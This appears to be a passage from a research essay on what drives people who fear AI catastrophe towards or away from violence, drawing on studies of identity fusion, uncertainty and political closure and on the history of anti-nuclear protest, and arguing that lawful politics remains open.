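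*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation between fusion and support for extreme acts on the group's behalf was 0.50 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), which is high for psychology. In the 2021 review by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, fusion was the strongest of dozens of predictors of radical intentions.

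Varmann and colleagues nonetheless think their figure is probably too high. Most of the studies asked people what they would be willing to do, which is a poor guide to what they will do, and most measured fusion and willingness at the same time. Shared ordeals can produce fusion, so fighting may cause fusion as well as result from it. Results also varied widely between studies, and 64 of the 106 came from Spain.

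It isn't clear that fusion differs much from strong loyalty. Ordinary identification with a group had a weaker average correlation, 0.37, but in unpublished studies the two measures performed about equally well. Fusion questions may simply use stronger language. But *The Role of Identity Fusion in Violent Extremism* (2025) describes research with current and former terrorists that supports the theory, so the evidence doesn't come only from people answering questionnaires at home.

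Fusion also predicts peaceful sacrifice. Identical twins tend to be more fused with each other than fraternal twins are, and more willing to sacrifice themselves for each other. Gómez, Vázquez and Atran (2023) report 31 studies in nine countries that measured willingness both to cooperate and to fight. In one, Spaniards who were fused with Ukraine, its president or the value of freedom were more willing to make personal sacrifices to help Ukrainians.

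The object of a person's devotion may decide whether it leads towards violence. Feigin, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *When the target matters*, surveyed 827 Spaniards about their country, a leader or a value, and then randomly assigned 834 Jewish Israelis to answer about one of the three. The table gives the correlations with fusion:

| Fused with | Support for violence (Spain / Israel) | Willingness to fight and die (Spain / Israel) |
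|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.56 |
| Leader | 0.18 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.53 |
| Value | 0.08 / −0.10 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

Fusion with a value predicted willingness to fight and die, but it had no significant link with support for violence in either country. Both findings can be true because the scale for willingness to fight and die includes statements such as "I would do anything to protect my value", which a pacifist on hunger strike could agree with.

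### Does certainty or uncertainty lead to extremism?

One common view is that certainty makes people more willing to use violence, because people who doubt their beliefs have a reason to wait. Psychologists study a related attitude called moral conviction, the sense that one's view of right and wrong is objectively true and binding on everyone. Scimex's *What makes a 'true believer' more likely to become an extremist?* summarizes research on gun rights and abortion rights in which moral conviction, sacred values and fusion were all associated with willingness to fight and die for the cause, and fusion was the strongest predictor.

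Rigid thinking may matter too. In 2019 Leor Zmigrod, Jason Rentfrow and Trevor Robbins tested how easily more than a thousand people adapted when the rules of a task changed. The less flexible people were more willing to endorse violence to protect their national group and more willing to die for it.

The social psychologist Michael Hogg starts from uncertainty rather than certainty. In his uncertainty-identity theory, people dislike being unsure who they are or where they belong, and joining a group relieves the feeling by telling them what to think and how to behave. Groups with clear boundaries, strict rules and a strong leader should do this best, which could explain why extreme groups attract people in a crisis. In a 2010 experiment, Hogg and two colleagues made some students feel uncertain about themselves and then showed them either a moderate or a radical campaign group. Students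 normally identified more with the moderate group, but uncertainty raised their identification with the radical one until the difference disappeared. The experiment involved no violence, so it is evidence about who joins an extreme group, not about who attacks.

Arie Kruglanski had earlier described a need for closure, the desire for a definite answer, almost any answer, in place of ambiguity. He also argues that people are on a quest for significance, meaning that they want to matter and be respected. In a 2018 paper, David Webber, Kruglanski and their colleagues connected the two ideas. They proposed that humiliation makes people unsure of their own worth, which increases their need for closure. Extreme ideologies then appeal to them by offering a clear way to matter again. Surveys of imprisoned militants in the Philippines and Sri Lanka supported this account, as did experiments with Americans.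 The surveys are hard to interpret, because prison is itself humiliating and may have caused some of the feelings the militants reported.

Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski made a better comparison in 2017, studying 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States, some violent and some not. People who had suffered failures at work or in their relationships were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radical friends or relatives. But the researchers inferred the loss of significance from life events that can also bring poverty, anger and free time.

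Hogg's theory is about uncertainty over oneself, while the view that certainty is dangerous is about certainty over a cause, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A person can start out unsure of who they are and later become certain about a cause. Čavlović (2025) compares Hogg's theory with two others, including fusion theory, and concludes that a violent group's identity reshapes its members' personal identities, which fits that sequence.

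The two views lead to different advice. If certainty about the cause is the main problem, friends should challenge the belief. But if the belief relieves someone's doubts about their own worth, challenging it could make them hold on harder, and a job or new friends might help more. Psychologists haven't settled on one theory. *The Cambridge Handbook of the Psychology of Violent Extremism* (2025), edited by Obaidi and Kunst, has separate chapters on self-uncertainty, the quest for significance, identity fusion and devoted actors.

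### Is the survival of humanity a sacred value?

Researchers usually call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for any sum of money. Almost everyone would refuse to trade away humanity's survival, so holding it sacred can't explain why one person who fears AI catastrophe might attack somebody while thousands of others write to their representatives.

A more revealing question is whether someone would accept a small risk of extinction in return for a large benefit, such as an end to cancer. Some people who fear AI catastrophe would accept a low enough risk, while others would accept none. If the results from Israel and Palestine apply to the second group, an executive who responds to their fears by promising enormous wealth may make them angrier. An executive who admitted past recklessness might calm them more, though it is harder to say what AI companies hold sacred and could give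 up.

In *When group membership gets personal*, Swann, Jetten and colleagues (2012) distinguish local fusion, or feeling at one with people one knows, from extended fusion, or feeling at one with a large group of mostly strangers. Humanity would be the largest such group, but it is an odd case for this theory because it has no human outsiders. Someone who felt at one with all of humanity would feel at one with AI executives too, unless they had come to see those executives as humanity's enemies.

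Feigin and colleagues' findings are the closest evidence on this point, but they could support either of two predictions. They suggest that fusion with a value may not lead to support for violence because people chose peaceful values, such as solidarity and social justice. Concern for everyone's survival is similar, so it might restrain people in the same way. But they also suggest that people feel less need to defend a value by force because nobody can physically hurt it. That doesn't apply to humanity, which consists of billions of people who can die. Someone who pictures their own children when they think about extinction may treat the cause more like a family than like an abstract value.

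Local fusion may be the greater concern. A few campaigners who live together and have been arrested together could become fused with one another, and fusion with a group is associated with support for violence. Whether they used violence would still depend partly on what the group believed about it.

### Do probabilities and doubt protect people?

Many people who fear AI catastrophe state their belief as a probability and take pride in changing their minds. This ought to help in some ways, because stating a probability reminds people that they may be wrong, and lowering an estimate from 40% to 20% is easier than renouncing a faith. If Zmigrod and colleagues are right about mental flexibility, people who readily revise their views should also be less willing to kill or die for a group.

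But someone who is careful about one question can be careless about others. They may put the chance of extinction at a cautious 30% and still feel sure that a particular executive is to blame, that the company would slow down without that person, and that the public would be grateful. An attack depends on all of these beliefs, and doubt protects people only if they apply it to each one. If they gave each of the last three an even chance, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true would be only one in eight, even before accounting for doubt about extinction.

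Doubting the forecast also does little to help people who are mainly uncertain about themselves. A student who expects AI to make their training worthless may feel lost whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 50%. On Hogg's theory, such a student might welcome a group that told them exactly who they were and what to do.

The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had written only that extinction was probable. If prosecutors are right about what he did, he didn't need to be certain of extinction to act.

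### When the stakes replace certainty

Enormous stakes can make a small probability feel as urgent as a certainty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% is nearly sure it won't happen, but 1% of eight billion people is still an expected loss of 80 million lives. If that person also counts a trillion people who might otherwise be born later, the expected loss rises to about ten billion. Lowering the estimate from 90% to 1% divides the expected loss by only 90, so a person can become far less certain of extinction and still feel that almost nothing else matters.

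People who decide by multiplying probabilities by lives will in principle trade anything for anything else, which is nearly the opposite of holding a sacred value and refusing to calculate. Both kinds of people can end up dismissing ordinary limits on what they may do.

The multiplication supports a large effort to reduce the risk, but it justifies violence no better than the argument from defence of others does. Someone might think that an attack has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the attack would then seem to save 1,600 of the eight billion people alive. If the two chances were reversed, it would seem to lead to 1,600 more deaths, and the person would be choosing between the two estimates on a hunch alone.

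A person acting alone has a further reason to distrust such a hunch. When many people can each take the same drastic step, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its benefits, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If 10,000 people consider an attack that would do harm, and each has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, about ten of them will reach that conclusion.

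Some people refuse to kill regardless of the calculated consequences. They treat the rule against killing as a sacred value, so devotion can also prevent violence. Their refusal may not always hold. Ginges and colleagues note that people who refuse to trade a sacred value for money will sometimes trade it for another sacred value. Someone who believes that humanity's survival requires a killing faces such a trade.

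## Does violence follow when people think lawful politics has failed?

Someone who believes humanity's survival requires a killing has usually also concluded that no lawful action would be enough. Political scientists have long suspected that this conclusion helps turn discontent into violence. Crenshaw (1981) gave an early and influential account in *The Causes of Terrorism*, comparing campaigns from tsarist Russia to 1970s West Germany.

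### Grievance and closure

Crenshaw separated conditions that make terrorism possible, such as dynamite, railways and weak policing, from those that give people a reason for it. One reason she named is the belief that one's group has been wronged, as when an ethnic minority faces discrimination. The other is a lack of opportunity to take part in politics. A sudden event, often a government's unexpected use of force against protesters, may then exhaust people's patience. In the 1870s the Russian state blocked legal opposition but policed its opponents inefficiently. Its harsh treatment of a populist movement helped produce Narodnaya Volya (People's Will), the group that killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881.

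Crenshaw's second reason describes a political system, but people act on what they believe about the system. Perceived closure is the belief that no lawful route to change remains, whether or not this is true. "Terrorists may argue that they had no choice," Crenshaw wrote, "but their perceptions may be flawed." The difference between belief and reality matters because terrorism also occurs in countries with free elections. Crenshaw noted that it was the method of the privileged in West Germany, Italy and Japan, where some groups distrusted the state, were impatient with slow legal methods, or had no interest in winning over a majority.

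A person can feel wronged and still trust the courts, or think politics is hopeless without feeling wronged. Both attitudes are far too common to explain violence. About a third of US Muslims, nearly 700,000 adults, saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam, yet the 117 Islamist plots and attacks that McCauley cites amount to only about seven a year. Thinking politics is hopeless is also widespread, and many people who give up on politics simply stop voting.

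The two conditions together may be more dangerous than either alone, as the *Fueling the fire* survey suggested for anger and the feeling of being ignored. In a study by Bartlett and colleagues, nonviolent radicals were more likely than terrorists to have joined protests, so lawful activity may give people an outlet for a grievance. But people who already reject violence may also be more likely to protest, and Crenshaw found that many terrorists had started out in peaceful opposition. Even both conditions together rarely lead to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko quote John Horgan's observation that very few people in Northern Ireland, even among those who marched, became directly involved with the Provisional IRA.

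Crenshaw thought terrorism might be most likely where a small elite is deeply dissatisfied and most people are passive. That resembles the pattern in Jain's poll, where few of the voters who expected extinction from AI treated it as a priority. But many peaceful causes also begin with a few committed people and an indifferent public. The pattern also doesn't depend on apocalyptic belief. In *Political Explanations*, Crenshaw (2005) described terrorism as a strategy that is rooted in political discontent and that people have justified through nationalism, revolution, religion and defence of the status quo.

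### Do open political systems have less terrorism?

If blocked politics were the main cause of terrorism, democracies should have less of it than other countries. Between 1968 and 1997 they had more, according to Chenoweth (2012), in *Is Terrorism Still a Democratic Phenomenon?*

One explanation is that different parts of democracy have opposite effects. Li (2005), in *Does Democracy Promote or Reduce Transnational Terrorist Incidents?*, studied about 119 countries from 1975 to 1997. Countries with more democratic participation had fewer transnational incidents (attacks whose victims, perpetrators or location involve more than one country), while those with more constraints on the government had more. Li reasoned that people who can take part in politics rely less on terror, but that courts and legislatures limit what a government can do to terrorists. Countries with proportional electoral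 systems, which make it easier for small parties to win seats, had fewer incidents than those with majoritarian or mixed systems.

In *Does the Electoral Process Cause Less Terrorism?*, Bjørnskov and Eskildsen found something similar in 76 countries. Higher voter turnout was associated with fewer attacks in democracies and, more surprisingly, in autocracies. Perhaps even a weak election gives people some sense of influence. But a government that can get most people to vote may also be good at monitoring them, which could also explain why there were fewer attacks.

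Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler, in *Regime Types and Terrorism*, argue that full democracies and strict autocracies have the least terrorism, and countries between them have the most. On a scale from −10 for the strictest autocracy to 10 for the fullest democracy, countries between −5 and 0 averaged 6.4 domestic attacks a year, and those between 0 and 5 averaged 13.6. People in these middle countries have enough freedom to organize an attack but too little influence to settle their grievances peacefully. People in strict autocracies have serious grievances and no say in politics, but the state leaves them little chance to act.

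This fits the pattern Chenoweth (2013) describes in *Terrorism and Democracy*, a review of earlier research. Wealthy, established democracies mostly avoided high levels of chronic terrorism between 1968 and 1997, although foreign groups often targeted those that sent troops abroad. Countries moving to democracy had more domestic terrorism than either established democracies or autocracies. Chenoweth found very little agreement among researchers about why.

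These studies provide only indirect evidence about perceived closure, because they use country-level data and don't measure whether individuals have given up on lawful politics. Most also compare different countries with one another, and those countries differ in far more than their political systems. Gaibulloev and colleagues note that when researchers used the stricter method of comparing each country with itself over time, the key measures of democracy were no longer statistically significant. So greater political participation may reduce terrorism, or peaceful countries may simply tend to have more participation.

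### Why democracies still see attacks

Chenoweth lists five explanations for the number of attacks in democracies. Free movement and civil liberties make attacks easier to organize. Many groups compete for attention, and some use violence to get it. A free press gives attackers publicity and reports attacks that a dictatorship might hide. Elected governments may be more likely to give in to violent demands. And democratic institutions can become deadlocked, which frustrates people who want change.

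Chenoweth's main objection to the first explanation is that freedom gives people an opportunity to attack but no motive. The United States received the highest possible score for freedom every year from 1973 to 2011, while the number of attacks there rose and fell. Publicity can't be the whole answer either, because Canada, Switzerland and Australia have free presses and little terrorism. *Democracy, Foreign Policy, and Terrorism* (Savun and Phillips, 2009) argues that democracies attract foreign attackers because they tend to be active abroad, but that wouldn't explain an American attacking an American company.

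Political deadlock is the explanation closest to the belief that lawful politics has failed. Young and Dugan (2011), in *Veto players and terror*, counted each country's "veto players", the people and institutions whose agreement a new policy needs, such as a president, a second chamber or a coalition partner. Countries with more veto players had more attacks. France, which at times had as many as ten, averaged six fatal attacks a year between 1970 and 1997, while Canada, which had few, averaged less than one. Canadian separatists also secured a referendum on Quebec's sovereignty in 1995, which they narrowly lost. The finding held under several definitions of terrorism and several statistical methods, but not in a separate database that covers only transnational attacks.

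If Young and Dugan are right, people can vote freely and still see little chance of changing policy. This is relevant to AI policy in the United States, where either chamber of Congress or the president can block a bill. But deadlock also blocks laws that AI companies want, so it doesn't always favour one side.

### A theory about AI and political violence

Veilleux-Lepage also applies these ideas to AI in an article on the accountability gap, sorting grievances into three domains. The first, the economic order, includes lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the environmental costs of data centres. The second, state and institutional power, includes surveillance, automated warfare and the failure to regulate AI. The third, the social and personal fabric, covers loneliness, lost identity and direct harm, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

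The "tempo problem," as Veilleux-Lepage calls it, makes all three worse. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its launch, whereas electricity took decades to reach nearly every American home. Courts, regulators and retraining schemes still take years to respond. Harm can therefore build up before anyone offers a remedy, and people may conclude that none is coming.

Fear of extinction belongs to the second domain, but it differs from the other grievances because the harm hasn't happened yet. A displaced worker can receive compensation or find a new job, but nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, and a law that prevented it would leave no visible proof that it had worked. Veilleux-Lepage argues that violence over this grievance depends on a credible threat and the belief that legitimate alternatives have closed. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament also feared a harm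 that hadn't happened, and they stayed mostly nonviolent.

Veilleux-Lepage says that the article is theoretical, tests no hypotheses against a representative dataset and does not predict when violence will occur. It draws mainly on cases from North America and Western Europe. Veilleux-Lepage also acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people experience these anxieties while fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone, and argues that this is because grievance is necessary but not sufficient for such violence.

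Even that claim is hard to test. Almost any attacker can name a grievance and say that nobody would listen, so researchers can find both conditions afterwards in nearly every case. The article also calls the belief that lawful routes are closed the most consistent precondition for violence, but Crenshaw describes groups that had lawful routes and lacked the patience to use them. Historical comparison gives the theory some support. The sociologist Dieter Rucht found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they talked to opponents of nuclear power early and made concessions. In France, police killed a protester and injured more than a hundred others at a reactor site in 1977, and parts of the movement turned to sabotage.

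### How closed are the channels for AI?

People who fear AI catastrophe can point to political defeats. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. Veilleux-Lepage cites the journalist Brian Merchant's reporting that OpenAI lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, spent millions opposing regulation in California and Europe, and worked against a California bill on AI and child safety. The industry has also put $100 million into a political fund.

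President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI rules. In AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*, Mauro Lubrano warns that if the authorities don't regulate, "people affected are going to take action". He is probably right, but most of the action will be letters, lawsuits and votes.

Other evidence suggests that lawful politics still works. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill. That September California passed a narrower law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one in December. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Trump's order could not repeal any state law by itself, though it directed federal lawyers to challenge such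 laws in court.

Opponents of data centres have had more visible success. According to the monitoring group Data Center Watch, $98 billion in projects were blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. So when the gunman fired at the Indianapolis councillor's home the following year, peaceful campaigners were often winning on the same issue.

The US public is also unenthusiastic about AI. The National (2025) reports a Pew poll in which only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Campaigners' difficulty is that few voters rank the issue highly, so politicians feel little pressure. Lawful politics is therefore underused rather than closed. People who want to apply more pressure can join groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes as reflecting "genuine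 public concern, not extremism".

On 30 November 2026, two leading AI companies and a government moved towards what campaigners want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

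None of this is binding yet. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. Still, these statements make it hard to argue that nobody in power is listening.

Overall, the evidence suggests that people can still influence AI policy through lawful politics, though the process is slow and sometimes favors the companies. Slow progress is little comfort to someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027, so a new forecast could make people feel that lawful politics has failed even if nothing in politics had changed.

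### When executives call AI inevitable

Executives may add to the despair by describing AI as something nobody can stop. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) say that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) criticizes mainstream discussion for treating enormous upheaval from AI as a settled fact to which people "can only adapt". Companies have a financial reason to encourage this view. Maréchal notes that SpaceX's 2026 pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the industry was about to create AI more intelligent than humans.

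This argument differs from Abrams's complaint about apocalyptic language. A warning that AI could kill everyone gives a frightened listener something to do if a proposal for a law follows it, but a cheerful promise that AI will transform every job, whatever anyone thinks, does not. No published study appears to have measured whether such talk of inevitability makes people more willing to use violence, so the argument rests on its plausibility.

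Believing that AI is inevitable could also make people give up. If competition between companies and countries is too strong for any government to stop, one person with a weapon can't stop it either. The dangerous belief is the narrower one that law can't stop AI but force can. That belief is hard to defend because a government can restrain every company in its territory at once, and no attacker can.

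Executives can weaken that belief by admitting that they have a choice. Altman and Brockman did so when they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Anthropic's six-week delay may be too short to matter much technically, but it shows that a company can choose to slow down.

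## Why did people who feared nuclear annihilation stay mostly nonviolent?

In October 1983, roughly three million people across Western Europe marched against new American nuclear missiles. The missiles arrived anyway a few weeks later. Many marchers believed that a war that could end humanity had become more likely, and they had just seen elected governments overrule them. Hardly any turned to violence. They are the closest secular comparison for people who fear AI catastrophe, because they also thought everyone might soon die and blamed specific governments and companies.

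Most of the serious violence came from the conflict over nuclear power stations, so opposition to them needs to be considered separately from opposition to nuclear weapons. People who opposed the weapons feared a war that might kill everyone, while people who opposed power stations mostly feared accidents, waste and radiation near their homes. Many people joined both campaigns, but early opponents of the bomb didn't necessarily object to reactors. Nehring (2004), in *Cold War, Apocalypse and Peaceful Atoms*, examines how British and West German campaigners against the bomb saw both the dangers and the possible benefits of nuclear energy between 1955 and 1964.

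### Protest against nuclear weapons

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in Britain in 1957 and became known for its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. In 1960 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others set up the Committee of 100, whose supporters deliberately broke the law by sitting down in streets and at military bases. They were impatient with ordinary politics, but they kept to nonviolence. Police arrested more than 1,300 people at one London sit-down in September 1961, and a court jailed Russell, who was 89, for a week. CND revived around 1980 and had about 100,000 national members by the mid-1980s.

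In the United States, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. Nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze that year approved it, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983.

Women set up a peace camp at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, in September 1981. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around its nine-mile fence. Over the following years they blocked gates, cut through the fence and went to prison.

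The Plowshares activists went further and damaged weapons. In September 1980 eight Christian activists, including the Jesuit priest Daniel Berrigan, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on missile nose cones, poured blood on documents and waited for the police. Others have since carried out about a hundred similar actions. Some of the activists went to prison for years, but none appears to have injured anyone.

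The West German peace movement of the 1980s was the largest social movement in the country's history. Lyons writes that people who used violence remained isolated within it, although squatters in West Berlin were fighting street battles with the police in the same years.

### The Litton bombing

The best-known exception among opponents of nuclear weapons is Direct Action, a small Canadian anarchist group. On 14 October 1982 its members bombed a Litton Industries plant in Toronto that made guidance systems for cruise missiles. They phoned a warning, but the bomb went off early and injured about ten people, including police officers and Litton workers. The group apologized for the injuries.

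Nuclear war was only one of its causes. Members had bombed an electricity substation that May, and in November they helped firebomb three pornography shops. Ann Hansen, one of the bombers, said at her trial that her moral duty outweighed her duty to obey the law. The Plowshares activists believed the same but did not use methods that could easily kill someone by mistake.

Litton said the bombing slowed production by no more than a week. Police then tapped the phones of people in a peaceful group that had been campaigning against the plant. Hansen later pointed out that 15,000 people attended a demonstration against cruise missiles two weeks after the bombing. But protest against the missiles was growing in many countries that year, so the bombing may not have caused the turnout.

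### Violence over power stations

Some of the largest protests against nuclear power stations were peaceful. The Clamshell Alliance formed in 1976 to oppose a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and the next spring police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the site. In West Germany, protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl in 1975, and the plant was never built. According to Science for the People's *Atomkraft—Nein Danke*, the protesters left after the government agreed to wait for a court ruling, and in 1977 the court decided that the plant could not go ahead as designed.

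Other German protests turned violent. Demonstrators fought the police at the fences of Brokdorf in 1976 and Grohnde in 1977. In February 1981 about 100,000 people defied a ban to march at Brokdorf, and a minority attacked the police. In 1986, clashes at Wackersdorf, the site of a planned nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, injured hundreds of people.

On 18 January 1982 Chaïm Nissim, a Swiss environmental activist, fired five rockets at Superphénix, a reactor under construction at Creys-Malville in eastern France. He had obtained them through the terrorist Carlos the Jackal. The rockets damaged the building but hurt nobody, and the reactor's core was still empty. Nissim later represented the Green Party in Geneva's parliament and only admitted to the attack in 2003. The attack didn't stop the project. The French government closed Superphénix in the late 1990s, after the Greens had joined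 a governing coalition.

The deadliest campaign was in the Basque Country, where the armed separatist group ETA opposed a nuclear plant at Lemóniz. Its bombs killed three workers there in 1978 and 1979. In 1981 it kidnapped the plant's chief engineer, demanded the plant's demolition within a week, and murdered him. Tens of thousands of Basques marched against the killing. ETA murdered another senior engineer the following year, and the company suspended work.

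Lemóniz is the strongest example for the claim that such violence works, because the plant never opened. But a new Spanish government also halted unfinished plants far from the Basque Country, so it might have cancelled Lemóniz anyway. ETA was fighting for independence, not to prevent a catastrophe, and it killed more than 800 people over its history.

Most of the other attacks on people came from groups that were already violent for other reasons. In 1981 the Revolutionary Cells, a German far-left network, killed the economics minister of the state of Hesse, who supported nuclear power and a new airport runway. They said they had only meant to wound him. In 1986 the Red Army Faction, another far-left group, murdered a Siemens executive and his driver, citing the executive's alleged part in talks on American missile defence. These groups already wanted to destroy a state or an economic system,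 and nuclear technology gave them another reason to attack it.

### Did training keep protesters peaceful?

Many campaigns required people to practise staying calm under arrest or attack before taking part, and organized them into affinity groups of perhaps a dozen who made decisions together and looked after one another. *Civil Disobedience and the German Courts* traces these methods from Gandhi and the American civil rights movement, through the power-station protests of the 1970s, to the German blockades against Pershing missiles. In *The Peace Blockade and the Rise of Non-Violent Civil Disobedience*, Dundas calls the Clamshell Alliance a prime example of a method that campaigns across the United States shared.

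Training gave each protester companions who would notice if they became violent, and it made outsiders easier to spot. *Grassroots and Gewaltfreie Aktionen* credits the core activists in West Germany's missile protests with a sincere effort to build a national tradition of nonviolence, which the more doctrinaire left-wing movements before them had lacked.

The disciplined missile blockades and the fighting at Brokdorf happened in the same country within a few years of each other, and the contrast is some evidence that nonviolence training worked. But people who agree to attend such training are probably more peaceful to begin with, and nobody appears to have compared them with similar people who had no training. The peaceful campaign against Litton also used affinity groups, and a booklet by the Cruise Missile Conversion Project had chapters on affinity groups, property damage, and violence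 and nonviolence. These efforts did not restrain Direct Action, which planned its attack separately.

### Churches and professions

Religious leaders gave the protests against nuclear weapons respectability and moral rules. An Anglican priest, Canon John Collins, helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND). A group called Ground Zero protested against the Trident submarine base at Bangor, Washington. Its members trespassed there once a month for several years, according to the Satyagraha Foundation's *Founding a Nonviolent Community at Bangor, Washington*. According to the foundation's *Life at Ground Zero of the Nuclear Arms Race*, Raymond Hunthausen, the Catholic archbishop of Seattle, supported the group, called Trident the "Auschwitz of Puget Sound" and urged people to withhold taxes.

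Hunthausen's comparison of the submarines to Auschwitz was about as strong as moral language gets, but it didn't lead to attacks on their crews or builders. One reason may be that he told his listeners how to respond and supported a group with a strict rule against violence. Doctors and scientists, who had careers to lose, also campaigned in large numbers.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly examples. ETA also had roots in Catholic youth groups, and Nissim had an engineering degree, so neither a religious upbringing nor a professional education reliably prevents violence. Active membership of a church that opposes violence may do more to prevent it, but to find out, researchers would have to measure membership among both peaceful and violent protesters.

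### Access to politicians and the chance of success

If people turn violent when politicians shut them out, protest should be more moderate in open political systems. In *New social movements and political opportunities in Western Europe*, Kriesi, Koopmans and colleagues (1992) tested this prediction in four countries. They expected disruptive protest in France, where a strong central state tended to ignore or repress challengers, and moderate protest in Switzerland and the Netherlands, where governments tended to include them. They counted protests reported in one newspaper in each country from 1975 to 1989.

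Street protest for all causes was about equally common everywhere, with 216,000 to 237,000 participants per million inhabitants. Petitions varied much more. The table sets them beside figures on nuclear power from Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, which drew on the same newspapers.

| Country | People signing petitions, all causes (per million) | People in anti-nuclear protests (per million) | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share reached in 1988 |
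|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 24,000 | 9,000 | 68% | 70% |
| West Germany | 140,000 | 26,000 | 47% | 34% |
| Netherlands | 304,000 | 15,000 | 43% | 5% |
| Switzerland | 207,000 | 24,000 | 44% | 37% |

The petition figures are good evidence that people use moderate methods more where governments respond to them. They are weaker evidence about violence, because the total for street protest includes everything from peaceful marches to violent attacks. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared anti-nuclear movements in the United States, France and West Germany, and judged the theory of political openness too simple to explain why protesters chose such different methods. The theory also can't explain differences within one country, such as those in Karapin's *Protest Politics in Germany*, which covers nine German cases with methods ranging from conventional participation to violent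 militancy.

The exceptions fit the theory only partly. Nissim came from Switzerland, the most open of the four countries, where citizens could vote on nuclear power. But they had no vote on the French reactor at Creys-Malville, about 70 kilometres from Geneva. Tompkins describes it as a major site of cross-border protest and says a consortium of state-backed European companies was building it. ETA, however, murdered the two engineers after the Basques had gained their own elected parliament.

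Koopmans and Duyvendak found that protest was strongest where the movement had partly succeeded, as in West Germany and Switzerland. Complete failure seems to have made people give up. French opponents had hoped that a Socialist government would cut the nuclear programme, but after taking power in 1981 the Socialists continued it almost unchanged, and the movement shrank. In 1978 slightly more French people thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than thought it worthwhile, but by 1987 the reverse was true. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people stopped seeing nuclear power as a problem because they couldn't change it.

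The French antinuclear movement is a useful check on the idea that people turn to violence when they believe political channels are closed. Nissim fired his rockets eight months after the Socialists took power, but nearly everyone else who had opposed French reactors either kept protesting peacefully or stopped protesting.

Success didn't guarantee peace either, since the clashes at Brokdorf came after the victory at Wyhl. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 frightened people across Europe, but the number of protests rose sharply only in West Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated at Wackersdorf less than a month earlier. The protests included mass demonstrations and the sabotage of electricity pylons. In the Netherlands, where the government quickly postponed a decision on new reactors, only a few dozen people attended the rallies. Partial success, combined with a concrete project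 to oppose, seems to keep a movement active, but it doesn't determine whether members stay peaceful.

### Were the movements too large, or their targets too hard to reach?

A large movement contains more people who might attack someone, but it also contains more moderates who would object, and its leaders have more public support to lose. The size of the West German peace movement probably helped it isolate people who wanted to fight. But size was not enough to do this at Brokdorf or in the Basque Country, where mass demonstrations against Lemóniz did not restrain ETA.

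A less flattering explanation is that opponents of nuclear weapons had no useful target. Soldiers guarded the warheads, several governments controlled them, and no individual's death would have ended the arms race. But the Plowshares actions are strong evidence that some targets were accessible. Eight people walked into a missile plant with hammers, and someone else could have walked in with a gun. Most weapons scientists and company executives also lived without bodyguards.

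The other part is more convincing. An attacker could imagine completely stopping a single unfinished reactor, but not thousands of warheads. That would help explain why power stations attracted more violence than nuclear weapons did, even though far fewer people thought reactors would end the world. The pattern could also have other causes, since protesters at building sites faced lines of police in front of a fence.

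Of these explanations, political access has the most systematic evidence, though that evidence is mainly about peaceful methods. A comparison within Germany offers suggestive evidence for training. The idea that attackers need a target they think they can stop is consistent with where the violence happened.

### How the movement against dangerous AI compares

The groups that protest against dangerous AI have similar rules against violence. Pause AI keeps to lawful protest, while Stop AI blocks doors and accepts arrest, much as the Committee of 100 did. Stop AI's break with one of its founders suggests that it takes nonviolence seriously. But many people who fear AI catastrophe know the subject mainly from reading and online discussion, and have no affinity group to notice if they change.

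Churches play a much smaller part in the movement warning about AI than they did in the nuclear protests, but scientists play at least as large a one. Many of the movement's best-known figures are researchers with reputations to protect, and some work for the companies they worry about. The movement has good access to people in power but no mass membership comparable to CND's.

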